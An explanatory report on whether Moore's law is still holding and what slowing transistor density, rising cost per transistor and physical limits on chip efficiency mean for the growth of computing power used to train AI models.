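# Whether Moore's Law Will Keep Driving AI Progress

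## What Moore's law says and how it connects to AI

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, described the trend in 1965, and it roughly held for about fifty years. It matters to artificial intelligence because building AI models takes enormous numbers of arithmetic operations, and for decades each generation of chips did more of them for the same money. Many AI forecasts assumed this would continue. Whether it is continuing and how much AI would lose if it stopped are separate questions that require different evidence.

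A transistor is an electrical switch. In the standard design, current flows through a silicon channel between two contacts. A metal electrode called the gate sits over the channel, behind a thin layer of insulation, and turns the current on or off. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that holds many transistors (now billions) and the wires between them. A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named with a length such as "3 nm" (three nanometres). Until the early 2000s, that number followed the length of the gate. Around 2012, manufacturers began to build the channel as an upright fin, and the number lost its link to any dimension on the chip. The physicist Richard Jones, in *Moore's Law, past and future*, calls the number "entirely a marketing device".

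### Moore's two statements

Moore's original claim, in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), was about the cost of each component on a chip, such as a transistor or resistor. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package, so each component gets cheaper. But a more complex chip is more likely to contain a defect, so fewer of the finished chips work, and past some point the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, there is a number of components per chip that makes each one cheapest. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. The number had been doubling roughly every year, and ten more years at that rate would bring it to 65,000. Moore extrapolated from only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to *1965*,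 the Computer History Museum's short history of the law.

A decade later, yearly doubling had more or less held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by cause. The component count of the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning that designers had learned to waste less of the surface on wiring and gaps between components. He saw room for only perhaps another factor of four from such savings, so he predicted that growth would slow by the end of the decade to a doubling about every two years.

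That slower rate is what people now call Moore's law, a name that the Caltech professor Carver Mead popularised. The often-quoted "18 months" comes from another Intel executive, David House, who was estimating chip performance, not transistor counts. The factor of 20 for larger chips matters because a manufacturer can put more transistors on a chip by making it bigger, so transistors per chip and transistor density (the number per square millimetre) can grow at different rates. Jones describes Moore's law, which was never a law of nature, as an organising principle for an industry and its suppliers, who planned around it and so helped to make it come true.

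### Dennard scaling and its failure

More transistors do not in themselves make a computer faster. For about thirty years, though, smaller transistors were also faster, and they gave off no more heat per unit of area. Moore had noted this in 1965, and *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974), a paper from IBM, gave the exact rule. If an engineer divides a transistor's lengths and voltages by some factor κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ, the electric field inside it stays the same and the transistor works as before at a smaller size. The IBM team built transistors to test this with κ = 5, and the measured currents and voltages scaled almost exactly as predicted. In commercial practice, κ was about 1.4 per generation.

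| Quantity | Change under Dennard scaling | One generation (κ ≈ 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a transistor | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | 2 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.7 |
| Switching delay | 1/κ | 0.7, so about 1.4 times the speed |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | unchanged |

A switching circuit draws power in proportion to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt), V is the voltage and f is the switching frequency. One generation of scaling multiplies C by 0.7, V² by 0.49 and f by 1.4, so the power per transistor falls to about 0.48 of its previous level. Twice as many transistors, each using half the power, produce the same heat as before. Borkar and Chien (2011), in *The Future of Microprocessors*, call this "almost too good to be true". This scaling, together with better processor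 designs and on-chip memory, raised microprocessor performance 1,000-fold over twenty years.

Dennard and colleagues had also found the weak point, which was leakage current. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but a little current still leaks through below the threshold because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get over the barrier. The number that get over depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor doesn't change that. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that leakage grows about tenfold each time the threshold drops by 100 millivolts. Leakage was too small to matter at the old threshold of around 800 millivolts, but at 300 millivolts it would be about 100,000 times greater.

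By the 90 nm node, leakage had become a noticeable part of a chip's power, and designers largely stopped lowering the threshold voltage. They could not lower the supply voltage much either, since a transistor's speed depends on the gap between supply and threshold voltage. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, reported that supply voltages had been falling "slowly, if at all" since the 130 nm generation. Designers had also been roughly doubling clock frequency each generation, where Dennard's rule allowed a factor of 1.4, and power per unit of area had risen about 30-fold. Chips had already reached the limit of air cooling, about 130 watts per processor.

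Clock speeds stopped climbing around 2005. Hennessy (2019) reports that they had risen from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz over about forty years. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University show the effect on a standard benchmark for ordinary processors: performance grew by about 52% a year until 2003, then by 23% until 2011, then by 12%, and most recently by 3–4%. Transistor counts kept growing, and designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip.

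The failure of Dennard scaling hurt AI less than it hurt much ordinary software. By a rule of thumb that Borkar and Chien use, the speed of a single core rises with the square root of the number of transistors in it, so doubling the transistors makes it only about 40% faster. Two cores can do twice the work of one, but only if the software can divide the work between them, and much ordinary software cannot. Training a neural network, which means adjusting the model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the data, consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. That work is easy to divide among the many small cores of a graphics processing unit (GPU). Borkar and Chien add that programmers had seen little point in writing for specialised chips as long as the next ordinary processor would soon catch up. The failure of Dennard scaling removed that objection, and so probably helped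 the kind of chip on which AI now runs. Heat is still a problem because voltages hardly fall any more, so packing more transistors into a chip and running them all tends to make it hotter.

### Three senses of the law

Jones separates three things that people mean by "Moore's law". Strictly, it describes how many transistors fit on a chip. More loosely, it means that computing power keeps getting cheaper. In business books and talk of a coming "singularity", it means that technology as a whole advances exponentially. Jones rejects this last idea, arguing that at any time some of the many technologies are speeding up while others stagnate. Measurements of chips could not settle that question, but the claims about transistor density and cheaper computing can be checked, and the following sections present evidence on both.

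Transistor density and computing per dollar need not stop improving at the same time. Computer users care about speed and cost, not transistor counts as such, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) points out, and there are other ways to improve both. Jones holds that the law no longer applies to density but finds the matter "more arguable" for computing power. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, expect software, algorithms and hardware design to supply the later gains, though less steadily than miniaturisation did. The total computing power that AI developers use is a third, separate quantity. It can grow quickly even when the other two do not, if someone pays for more chips.

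### From density to capability

The connection between chips and AI can be written as a product:

**effective compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × running time × share of peak speed achieved × algorithmic gain**

The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying everything except the algorithmic gain gives training compute, the total number of operations that went into training a model, and Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend this as one of two ways to estimate it. (The other is to count the operations from the size of the model and of its training data.) Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, works through the case of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developers reported about 2,500 days of running time on Nvidia's V100 chip, added up over all the chips. The V100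 performs at most 125 trillion operations per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips achieved 30% of their peak:

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Large training runs typically reach 30–50%, so the 30% is within the normal range. Runs stay well below 100% because arithmetic circuits sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips.

Algorithmic gain covers improvements in method. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with a third of the operations, the gain is 3, and the same run is equivalent to about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP with the earlier method. The product gives only effective compute. Researchers have to measure separately how much more capable a model becomes when its effective compute doubles, and the answer differs from task to task.

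Density affects two factors in this product, the speed of each chip and the number of chips. Packing transistors more closely raises speed by leaving room for more arithmetic circuits on the same area of silicon. Designers can also raise speed by other means, such as less precise number formats or circuits that only multiply matrices, so a faster chip is not necessarily a denser one. The number of chips equals the budget divided by the price of a chip. If a new process node makes each transistor cheaper, the same budget buys more computing. But a denser node does not make transistors cheaper if its manufacturing cost rises in proportion to its density.

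The remaining terms depend little or not at all on transistor density. A company can double its budget, or train for six months instead of three, with the same chip design. Engineers can raise the share of peak speed that a training run achieves by improving software and the links between chips, and better algorithms also work on old hardware. Inference compute, the operations used to run a model after training, is a product of the same form.

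### Growth factors, doubling times and shares

Some authors give growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time. For a quantity that grows by a factor g each year,

**doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 1.41× a year gives 0.693 / 0.344, or two years, which is Moore's law. Growth of 5× a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the training compute of leading language models since 2020, gives 0.693 / 1.609, or 0.43 years: about five months.

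Small-looking differences in g become very large over time. Over ten years, growth of 1.41× a year multiplies a quantity by about 32, while growth of 5× a year multiplies it by nearly ten million. Hennessy estimates that processors improved by about 1.4× a year for forty years, or roughly a millionfold in all. At 5× a year, a millionfold increase takes less than nine years. The slower rate describes the performance of a processor and the faster one the operations in a whole training run, and the gap between them has to come from the other terms of the product. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* estimates that before about 2010 training compute doubled about every 20 months, which was close enough to Moore's law that a forecaster could use one trend in place of the other.

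Analysts use logarithms to work out how much of some growth came from each term. In Moore's 1975 figures, the component count rose 65,000-fold, which is 16 doublings. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 (4.3 doublings), finer lines a factor of 32 (5 doublings) and cleverness a factor of 100 (6.6 doublings), so their shares of the growth were 27%, 31% and 42%. Removing one term at a time doesn't give usable shares, because the final count would fall by 95% without larger chips, 97% without finer lines and 99% without cleverness, and these add up to nearly 300%. Epoch AI also uses logarithms to divide up the growth of training compute, taking the logarithm of each term's yearly factor over the sum of the logarithms.

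Calculating a share of this kind treats the factors as independent, although they are not fully independent. A developer may buy more chips because each one does more per dollar, and researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which also require chips. Even if faster chips account for a modest share of the growth in AI's computing power, the other factors might not have grown as fast without them.

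## Measurements of transistor density

The numbers in node names are not real lengths, so they are a poor guide to transistor density. Shrinking every length from 5 nm to 3 nm would fit 2.8 times as many transistors into the same area, since (5/3)² ≈ 2.8. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, advertised a gain of only about 1.3 times for N3E, the 3 nm version that most of its customers use, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*. Shrinking every length from 3 nm to 2 nm would give a further gain of 2.25 times, but TSMC's *Transistor Structure*, a page of research summaries, puts the gain at just over 1.15 times. It calls this gain, together with lower power or higher speed, a "full node benefit".

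The names also don't allow a comparison between companies. SemiWiki reports estimates that, among 2 nm-class processes, TSMC's maximum logic density is well above Intel's, with Samsung's third.

### The minimum transistor footprint

TSMC's *Moore's Law is not Dead* reports that a typical gate was still about 20 nm long in 2019. But density depends mostly on how close together the transistors and their wires can sit, which engineers describe with two distances. The contacted gate pitch is the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, including room for an electrical contact between them. The metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next in the tightest layer of wiring. Multiplying the two gives a transistor's minimum footprint, the smallest area it could occupy.

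For N3E, WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* lists a gate pitch of 48 nm and a minimum metal pitch of 23 nm:

48 nm × 23 nm = 1,104 nm²

A transistor footprint of 1,104 nm² is more than 120 times the 9 nm² area of a square with 3 nm sides. At that size, about 900 million transistors would fit in a square millimetre. Real chips hold several times fewer because a working circuit is several wires tall and needs gaps between its parts. The footprint is therefore much more useful for comparing nodes than for counting transistors.

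In *Moore's Law, past and future*, Jones plots the footprint for each node since the 350 nm process of 1994. Over the first five nodes, up to 2002, density doubled every 2.2 years, close to Moore's rate. It grew slightly more slowly over the last three generations of flat transistors, which ended in 2009. The change to fin-shaped channels kept the trend going for another decade or so. At the "2 nm" node, where the gate surrounds the channel, Jones finds a "marked levelling off". Jones bases the verdict on density on the fact that growth is no longer exponential when its doubling time keeps getting longer.

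Jones took the figures up to 2014 from a Stanford laboratory and the later ones from successive editions of an industry roadmap, so the most recent points in this series partly reflect what the industry planned. The footprint also does not count any density that designers gain by rearranging circuits without moving the gates or wires closer together, and much recent progress has been of that kind.

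### Logic, on-chip memory and main memory

A processor contains logic, which does the arithmetic, and SRAM (static random-access memory), which keeps data close to the logic. An SRAM cell normally uses six transistors to store one bit. Main memory, or DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), sits on separate chips and stores each bit as electric charge on a capacitor, with one transistor to control access. Logic, SRAM and DRAM no longer shrink together as they used to.

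Logic density has increased the most. TSMC's 3 nm processes offered 1.6 to 1.7 times the logic density of 5 nm, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node* reports. The gate pitch in N3E, one of those processes, was only about 6% tighter, and much of the gain came from redesign. Designers can shrink a block of logic by building its transistors from fewer fins, for example, or by running fewer wires through it. James's *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details* describes one such technique, FinFlex, which recovered some of the density that TSMC had given up in N3E to save money.

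SRAM offers little room for this. Its cell repeats millions of times across a chip, so engineers long ago gave it the smallest transistors and the tightest layout they could. Very small transistors also differ more from one another, and a cell with badly matched transistors can lose its bit. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported from a chip conference that the N3E cell took up 0.021 square micrometres (µm²), the same as at 5 nm. The cell in TSMC's original 3 nm process was about 5% smaller.

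Reports on the size of the 2 nm cell conflicted. Before TSMC presented the process in December 2024, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* put the new cell at about 0.0175 µm², which would have been a real recovery. At a conference two months later, TSMC gave the size as 0.021 µm² again, according to Lapedus in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*. SRAM density still rose by 10%, to 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, because TSMC connected more cells to each of the shared wires that carry their data and so needed fewer supporting circuits. The size of the gain depends on the baseline, and is just under 20% when measured against N3E, whose density Tom's Hardware lists as 31.8 megabits per square millimetre.

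The published numbers show how much room is left. A megabit is about 1.05 million bits, so the cells in one square millimetre of 2 nm SRAM cover

38.1 × 1.05 million × 0.021 µm² ≈ 0.84 mm²

or 84% of the area. The same sum for TSMC's 7 nm process, using the 25.0 megabits and 0.027 µm² that SemiWiki gives, comes to about 71%. SRAM density thus rose by 52% over the whole stretch from 7 nm to 2 nm. Smaller cells contributed a factor of 1.29 and the trimming of supporting circuits a factor of 1.19. If the cells stay at their present size, even removing every supporting circuit would yield only another 19%.

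Slow SRAM holds back the whole chip. TSMC's "chip density" assumes a mixture of 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits (those that handle continuous signals), as AnandTech explains. Suppose that these are shares of the older chip's area, that logic becomes 1.6 times denser and that the rest does not shrink at all. The new chip then needs

0.5 / 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 ≈ 0.81

of the old area, a density gain of 1.23. TSMC's advertised 1.3 is a little higher, presumably because some of the rest did shrink, and the densest 3 nm chips on sale hold about 35% more transistors per square millimetre than the densest 5 nm ones. Even if the logic shrank to nothing, half the area would remain, and the same design could never become more than twice as dense.

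DRAM now doubles in density only about once a decade. Each cell's capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to detect, so as cells get narrower, manufacturers have to make the capacitors taller and thinner. Closely packed cells also disturb one another. Reading one row many times in quick succession can flip bits in the rows beside it, and the number of reads this takes varies from one moment to the next. A manufacturer who tests a row only a few times may therefore overestimate how much disturbance it can withstand. *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) describes repeated tests on 150 rows per module across a range of memory modules. In general, a short test was likely to miss the worst value in 1,000 measurements by more when the chip was denser or the process was newer.

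Expressing these figures as doubling times makes the gap between logic and memory easier to see. The doubling times for TSMC's processes are calculated from the density gains it advertised or presented and the approximate dates production began.

| Quantity | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum footprint, industry-wide | 1994–2002 | about 12× | 2.2 years |
| Logic density, TSMC 5 nm to N3E | 2020–2023 | 1.6× | about 4.5 years |
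| Mixed chip density, TSMC 5 nm to 2 nm | 2020–2025 | 1.5× | about 9 years |
| SRAM density, TSMC 7 nm to 2 nm | 2018–2025 | 1.5× | about 12 years |
| DRAM density | recent years | – | about 10 years |

If density had doubled every two years, mixed chips would have become about six times as dense between 2020 and 2025. Even logic has fallen well behind its historical trend per year, because new nodes now arrive further apart. Its gain per node is still close to the trend, which is how WikiChip Fuse described logic in 2022. Memory density may matter more for AI than logic density, since arithmetic circuits already spend much of their time waiting for data.

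### Transistors per chip

Counts of transistors per chip show a milder slowdown. The most thorough recent record is a processor database from MIT and the consultancy Koomey Analytics. Jonathan Koomey and Zachary Schmidt began compiling data on CPUs (general-purpose processors) about five years ago, building on earlier collections, and later collaborated with Neil Thompson's group at MIT. The database, which also covers GPUs, became public on 17 November 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*).

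A month earlier, Koomey (2026), in *What's next for computing?*, had previewed its main graph for CPUs. The graph shows the geometric mean of transistors per chip from 1975 to 2025, beside a fitted trend and a line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". Neither post states a doubling time, and a journal article about the data was still under review in November. Because the geometric mean describes a typical processor, it could lag behind the largest ones if companies started to sell more small chips. A single trend line fitted to fifty years gives only an average pace, so evidence that the pace has changed has to come from the recent points.

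The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), a cruder, automated analysis of Wikipedia's list of microprocessors from 1970 to 2026, reached a different conclusion. Transistor counts on the list doubled every 2.12 years (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 2.20). The doubling time rose from 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data to 2.44 in the later half, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.16). The claim in the page's title that the law "still holds" is too strong, because failing to confirm a slowdown does not rule one out, and the estimate moved in the direction that Koomey reports. Wikipedia's editors also choose which chips to list, and they may well favour notable ones.

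The later chips on the list scatter far more widely around the trend line, which accounts for 88% of the variation in the earlier half of the list but only 35% in the later half. The Stochastic Parrot suggests that "a microprocessor" no longer refers to a single kind of product, which seems right, since the word now covers both a phone chip and a server processor assembled from many pieces of silicon.

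With those assembled processors, transistors per chip can keep growing even when density hardly does. Chip designers have little control over density. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found that density varied little among chips made on the same process, even between AMD and Nvidia GPUs. Designers who want more transistors on a given process therefore have to use more silicon.

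A hypothetical 400 mm² chip has 60 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's first 3 nm process, which the company introduced in late 2022, according to Semiconductor Digest. By late 2025, doubling every two years would require 2^1.5 = 2.83 times as many transistors, or 170 billion. The 2 nm process, at 1.15 times the density, fits 69 billion into the same area. The designer needs 170 / 69 ≈ 2.46 times as much silicon, about 985 mm². Current lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns with light, can expose at most 858 mm² at once, so the designer makes two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 490 mm² each and joins them in one package. The number of transistors per package has then kept up with Moore's law, while density has risen by 15%. On the logarithmic accounting described earlier, density supplied 13% of the growth and extra silicon 87%.

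Commercial products already combine dies made on different processes. Intel's Xeon 6+ server processor has 17 dies in one package, TweakTown reports: 12 for computing, 3 base dies underneath them and 2 for input and output. Only the 12 computing dies use Intel's newest process; circuits that barely shrink any more lose little by being made on an older one.

Extra silicon cannot replace density for long, though. If the hypothetical chip kept growing at the same rates for fifteen years, it would need 2.46⁵ ≈ 90 times its original area. That is about 36,000 mm², or about half of a standard 300 mm wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips. The extra silicon would also make the chip more expensive.

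### Cost per transistor

On cost, Moore's original subject, the news may be worse than on density. Leaving aside packaging and testing,

**cost per working transistor = wafer cost per mm² / (transistors per mm² × share of chips that work)**

Suppose a new process raises the cost of a wafer by 30% and the share of working chips stays the same. If density doubles, each transistor costs 1.3 / 2 = 0.65 times as much as before. If density rises by only 15%, each transistor costs 1.3 / 1.15 = 1.13 times as much. So transistors get cheaper at the 2 nm node only if the price of TSMC's wafers has risen by less than about 15%.

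Industry analysts think that shrinking transistors now raises the cost of each one. "Shrinking finally costs more," Patel and Ahmad (2022) wrote in a report on TSMC's 3 nm processes for the research firm SemiAnalysis, declaring the law dead in economic terms. Hutcheson (2025), of the firm TechInsights, reached the same verdict in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, arguing that the cost of a given area of wafer is rising faster than density because manufacturing keeps getting more complex. Hutcheson has championed the law for more than forty years, which lends the verdict some weight. But TSMC does not publish its wafer prices, so both judgements rest on outside estimates. A new process also usually becomes cheaper as the manufacturer learns to make fewer defective chips, so a comparison at launch can overstate its eventual cost.

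TSMC's choices support the analysts. The finest patterns at 3 nm were too small to print in one exposure, even with extreme ultraviolet light, so TSMC exposed some layers more than once. Each extra exposure takes up time on a machine that costs more than $100 million. For N3E, TSMC went back to single exposures on some of these layers, as James describes, and accepted a lower density to save money. That trade would have made little sense when density was the main way of making transistors cheaper.

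The slow scaling of SRAM adds to the problem. A design with a lot of on-chip memory shrinks very little on the new process, but its whole area still costs more because of the higher wafer price, which is why Tom's Hardware expected processors to become more expensive. TSMC's 2 nm transistors do run 15% faster than their predecessors or use 30% less power. More expensive transistors can still make computing cheaper if each one does enough extra work, although *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that gains in GPU performance have generally come with higher prices and energy use.

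### Whether Moore's law is dead

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has said for years that Moore's law is over. He repeated this in September 2022 while defending the prices of new graphics cards, citing the rising cost of wafers. Days later Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, replied that the law was alive and well. Intel's goal at the time was to go from about 100 billion transistors in a package to a trillion by 2030, a doubling every 2.4 years. On the evidence above, both could be roughly right, because Huang was talking about cost and Gelsinger about transistors per package.

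TSMC's 2019 post *Moore's Law is not Dead* argues that pessimists confuse the law with chip performance, when "Moore's Law is about density". The company's later figures weaken that defence, since mixed chip density has risen by a factor of only about 1.5 from its 5 nm process to its 2 nm one. The post also extends the definition to "system level density", which includes memory placed beside or on top of the processor in the same package. This broader measure can keep growing, but much of the growth comes from adding silicon.

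Others have changed the definition further. Hutcheson declares the old Moore's law dead on grounds of cost and proposes a new one, in which smaller features and better materials make chips more valuable. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the Belgian research institute imec has redefined the law around the size of circuit cells. *Quote of the day by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Moore's usual wording, which counts the transistors "incorporated in a chip", and in 1975 Moore openly included larger chips in the total. Gelsinger's version is therefore closer to Moore's wording than it may look, although Moore meant a single piece of silicon and expected each component to get cheaper.

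The companies also have a financial interest in their answers. Nvidia designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to TSMC, so it benefits if customers believe that progress now depends on design. TSMC and Intel have to persuade customers to pay for each new process. If Moore's law means that density doubles every two years, the manufacturers' own figures are enough to show that it has ended. Transistors have probably stopped getting cheaper, but the evidence for this rests on estimates. The number of transistors per package is still growing at close to the old rate, for customers willing to buy the extra silicon.

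## Physical limits and industry plans for further shrinking

Transistor density is growing more slowly because several physical problems get worse as transistors shrink. Engineers have found ways around most of these problems, but the solutions usually make chips more expensive. How much further engineers can go depends on how small a working transistor can be and how little energy a computation can use. Energy use matters because a chip that gets too hot cannot run all its transistors at once.

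### Leakage, light, wires and heat

The leakage that ended Dennard scaling came from electrons getting over the energy barrier in a switched-off transistor. In a very small transistor, electrons can also pass through the barrier. This effect, called tunnelling, comes from the wave nature of electrons and grows roughly exponentially as a barrier gets thinner. Electrons tunnel through the insulation under the gate and, if the channel is only a few nanometres long, from one end of the channel to the other. A short channel is also harder to control because the voltage at its far end lowers the barrier.

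Engineers have reduced leakage mainly by wrapping the gate around more of the channel. In fin transistors, the channel is a raised fin and the gate covers three sides of it. In the newest transistors, known as gate-all-around, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate covers all four sides of each. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated how much power leakage would waste in the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. At 10 nanoamps per transistor, a figure that earlier papers gave for conventional transistors, the chip's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts. At the leakage that another group measured for fin transistors, they would waste about 0.01 watts, roughly 50,000 times less. Real chips probably leak more than this lower figure, since designers accept some leakage to gain speed.

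The channel can't get much thinner or shorter, though. Lammers describes experiments at Intel with gates only 6 nm long, in which electrons scattered off the surfaces of any channel thinner than 3 nm, which reduced the current. Transistors also need room for their electrical contacts. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* quotes an early white paper from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a set of forecasts coordinated by the engineering association IEEE. The white paper forecast that gates would stop shrinking at about 12 nm and the gate pitch at 24 nm, of which the contact would take up 11 nm. It also forecast that shrinking would keep cutting costs until 2024. The gate pitch is still about 48 nm, so manufacturers slowed down well before they reached 24 nm.

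The wavelength of light limits how finely a machine can print. The half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next, is about

**half-pitch = k × wavelength / numerical aperture**

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the printing process but cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Today's extreme ultraviolet machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33. They print a half-pitch of 13 nm, according to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), so k is about 0.32. A newer type with an aperture of 0.55 reaches 8 nm, and Intel approved the first commercial one in December 2025. An aperture of 0.75, which so far exists only on roadmaps, would give about 6 nm.

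The wavelength of the light used to print chips makes small patterns expensive long before it makes them impossible. The tightest wires at the 2 nm node have a half-pitch of 11 nm, too fine for the older machines unless the manufacturer prints alternate lines in two separate exposures. IRDS (2020) called combining this technique with extreme ultraviolet light "a question of cost, not feasibility". *IBM lithography roadmap and need for future lithography tools* considers later machines with wavelengths below 5 nm, if they can be built.

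Narrower wires carry signals more slowly. Halving both the width and the height of a wire quadruples its resistance, and in very thin copper, electrons also scatter off the sides, which raises resistance further. A signal's delay depends on resistance times capacitance, and narrowing a wire raises its resistance more than it lowers its capacitance. Engineers at imec call this delay a bottleneck.

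Wires also use energy, because a chip has to charge them to send a signal. Ho and colleagues compared old roadmaps and found that capacitance per centimetre of wire did not fall between 2007 and 2022. In their rough figures, a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), sending one bit across the chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from main memory takes 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, some 500 times as much as the arithmetic, and smaller transistors do little to reduce that energy.

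All the energy a chip uses ends up as heat. The H100 gives off 700 watts from 814 mm² of silicon, or 0.86 watts per square millimetre. If a new process doubles transistor density and cuts the power of each transistor by 30%, heat per square millimetre rises by a factor of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, and the designer has to improve the cooling, lower the clock speed or leave some circuits idle. Engineers therefore have to keep reducing the energy per operation to fit more working transistors into the same area.

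### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A memory that holds one unknown bit can be in either of two equally likely states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k now stands for Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. After erasure the memory is always in the same state, and its entropy is k ln 1 = 0. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain an entropy of Q/T when they absorb heat Q. Therefore

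Q / T ≥ k ln 2, and so **Q ≥ kT ln 2**

At room temperature (300 kelvin), kT ln 2 is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2, but the difference is trivial compared with their other uncertainties.

The H100 performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second using 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 250 million times the Landauer limit. Newer chips are more efficient, but a gain of a few times still leaves them tens of millions of times above the limit.

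The factor of 250 million greatly overstates the remaining room for improvement because it compares a whole arithmetic operation with the erasure of one bit. A multiplication changes the state of many transistors. Ho and colleagues start from a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch each time. Because practical chips also need control circuits, Ho and colleagues allow for 30 to 3,000 switching events per operation. The number of transistors in a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many as a 4-bit one.

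A reliable switch also needs 10 to several hundred times more energy than the Landauer limit, because random thermal motion would keep flipping the bits at that limit. The table applies these corrections one after another, using the geometric midpoints of the paper's ranges. The last row is the paper's own result.

| What the comparison counts | How far the H100 is above the minimum |
|---|---|
| One bit erased per operation | about 250,000,000× |
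| About 4,800 switches per operation | about 51,000× |
| Enough energy for each switch to be reliable | about 850× |
| Energy to charge the wires as well | about 200× |

### The limit for today's kind of transistor

The estimate of about 200 applies to CMOS, the kind of circuit used in nearly all processors. Its transistors work in complementary pairs and lose their stored energy as heat whenever they switch. Reversible circuits recover most of that energy, and they could in principle go below the Landauer limit because they do not erase information. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible, optical, and analog computing because these would require redesigning the hardware from scratch.

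They calculate the energy of an operation as

**energy = (switches × energy per switch) + (wires × length × capacitance per length × voltage²)**

and draw each quantity at random, many times over, from the range they consider possible. The typical result is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit ones, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the room left could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

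Much of this room for improvement depends on very low voltages and very short wires. Cutting the voltage from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would reduce the energy of charging a wire 12-fold. But even an ideal transistor at room temperature needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold, so at low voltages the "on" and "off" currents become hard to tell apart. Published estimates of the lowest usable voltage range from 0.036 volts in theory to 0.5 volts in practice. Wire lengths depend on the gate pitch, and the paper's ranges include a pitch as small as 2.5 nm.

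Industry plans fall far short of that. The 2022 IRDS projected a gate pitch of 38 nm in 2037, a voltage of 0.6 V and no change in capacitance. With those values and 300 wires per 4-bit operation, the formula gives only about an 11-fold improvement over the H100. Better circuit design could add to this by reducing the number of wires each operation charges. But most of the possible 200-fold improvement would require changes to transistors and wires that manufacturers do not plan to make in the next decade.

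The historical trend in energy efficiency, called Koomey's law after Jonathan Koomey, can be used to estimate how long the remaining efficiency gains would take. Operations per joule doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, and have doubled about every 2.7 years since then. At the slower rate, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years (7.7 doublings), and an 11-fold gain would take about nine years.

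Efficiency seems to have followed the slower trend since Ho and colleagues wrote. Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer on computing hardware, got a rough estimate from an AI model that operations per joule in 16-bit and 8-bit formats rose 2.9-fold in the four years after late 2021, which is a doubling every 2.6 years.

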